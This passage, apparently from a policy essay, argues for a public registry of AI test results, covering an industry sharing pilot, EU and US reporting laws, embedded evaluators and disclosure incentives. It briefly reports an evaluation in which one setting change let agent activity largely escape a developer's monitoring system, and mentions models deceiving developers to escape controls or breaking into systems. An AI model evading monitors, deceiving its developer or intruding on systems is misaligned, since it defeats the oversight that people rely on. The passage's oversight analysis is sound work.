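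The forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share safety information, and six have taken part in a pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement limits recipients to nine safety and security uses, such as improving safeguards or designing tests, and none of these covers advertising or choosing a supplier.

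This is a sensible design for learning, and the closed membership works somewhat like PayNet's rule. But customers and insurers can't read what members share, and there is no category for passed tests, so a member that found no weakness could have nothing to share, just like one that never looked. The forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gives no figures or examples that an outsider could check.

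The forum also recommends that taking part shouldn't trigger a legal duty to report. This makes sense for near misses, because companies would stop mentioning them if each one led to a formal investigation. For serious incidents, the duty should depend on what happened, so that a company can't avoid it by telling its rivals first.

### Legal duties to report

Laws in Europe and the United States already require some developers to report on safety, but most of the detail goes to governments.

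| Duty | What it covers | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: report on a model before release | Passes and failures | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| EU Code of Practice: reports of serious incidents | Failures only | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| California's SB 53: report at launch by large developers | Passes and failures, in summary | Anyone, with some parts removed |
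| SB 53: summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Passes and failures, in summary | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53: reports of critical safety incidents | Failures only | The same office; the public gets an anonymous yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act: incident reports | Failures only | State officials |
| Illinois's SB 315: yearly independent audit | Compliance with the law, rather than single test results | At least the developer and its auditor |

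The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies that follow the code are also expected to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

SB 53's launch report is the closest of these to a full public registry. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must keep the complete version for five years. The main weakness is that the report covers the assessments in the developer's own safety framework, so a developer that promises fewer tests has fewer results to publish.

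The duty to report critical incidents covers few failed tests. SB 53's definition of a critical incident includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The other kinds of critical incident involve actual harm, in some cases death or injury. If a model broke into another company's systems during a test and injured nobody, the incident might therefore not count. Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

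None of these duties produces a list of planned tests, so readers can't check whether any results are missing. An Illinois auditor could find that a company followed its framework perfectly even if its model failed half the tests in it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessments could supply some of what the laws leave out. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee doing similar work.

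METR did the first one in March 2026, when a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which then largely escaped monitoring. METR considered this very hard to spot without inside knowledge. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had planned two days, but OpenAI agreed to further visits. They still couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

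The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. An evaluator who can read the internal logs can count the test runs, which would make it hard for a developer to publish only its best result.

Charnock and colleagues set out four options for what the public learns after an assessment: nothing, a statement that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Even the statement alone would be useful in a registry, because readers could see that a result existed and ask why it was missing. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive details, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the removals affected the conclusions.

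Charnock and colleagues say that a contract can reassure developers by including an exit clause that lets them withdraw before the findings come out. Such a clause would bring back selective disclosure unless the registry recorded the start of every assessment and each withdrawal. One-off assessments have a similar flaw because a developer can invite evaluators when it expects a good result.

Besides wanting to be invited back, evaluators may hope for a job at the company they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before joining a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. Banking supervisors and auditors face similar rules. But few people can currently do this work, and every restriction makes evaluators harder to find.

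### Making it cheaper to admit a failure

Suppose admitting a failed test would cost a developer $10 million in lost sales and legal expenses, and exposure by somebody else would cost $25 million. Hiding the failure is then cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below 40%, because 40% of $25 million is $10 million.

A hidden test result is more likely to be exposed if outside evaluators also contribute to the registry. Legal protection makes it cheaper for a developer to admit a bad result. If it cut that cost to $5 million, hiding the result would pay only when the chance of exposure was below 20%. A $25 million fine for concealment would lower the threshold to the same level on its own, by doubling the cost of exposure.

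Protection makes testing less risky because a bad result does the developer less harm. But a fine for concealment alone gives developers another reason not to test, since a developer that never runs a test has no result to conceal. A fine works better if the law also requires the test or if an outsider runs it.

Legal protection for developers who report failures to the registry should be fairly narrow. A law could stop people from using an entry as evidence against the developer that filed it, while still letting victims sue over the harm and prove their case in other ways. The protection could apply only to entries filed by a deadline, like the ten days American pilots have to report a mistake. It should not hide the failure from customers and insurers, because they could then no longer penalise an unsafe developer.

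Confidential tiers could deal with most of the remaining objections:

| Reader | What they could see |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Model version, test, verdict, number of runs and failures, tester, and any missing results |
| Insurers and large customers | Failure rates for particular tools and settings |
| Developers that contribute | Attack methods and ways to block them |
| Regulators and approved researchers | Full logs, including unfinished tests |

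The bottom tiers protect trade secrets and dangerous details. The top tier, which the public sees, has to include failures, or it would be something like the logo in McKernon and colleagues' proposal, which shows only that a model has an entry. Published failures will still harm a developer's reputation, and they should, because that harm is part of what might make developers take more care.

Customers and insurers could push reluctant developers to join a registry by requiring an entry for any model they buy or cover. A single customer has little influence. If joining costs a developer $30 million and each large customer brings in $2 million of profit, more than 15 such customers would have to threaten to leave before joining became worthwhile. A government that buys for many departments could apply enough pressure alone. A few big insurers could too, if businesses needed their cover. But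 insurers have no reason to worry about harm that their policies don't cover, so their requirements would do little to reduce harm to third parties unless the law made the insured company or the developer pay for it.

If buyers require a pass, developers will look for easy tests and lenient testers, much as hospitals whose death rates were published turned away their sickest patients. If buyers instead require a complete registry entry, with every run counted by someone outside the company, a developer can meet the requirement even with a failure on its record. Buyers could then decide whether the failure matters for their intended use.
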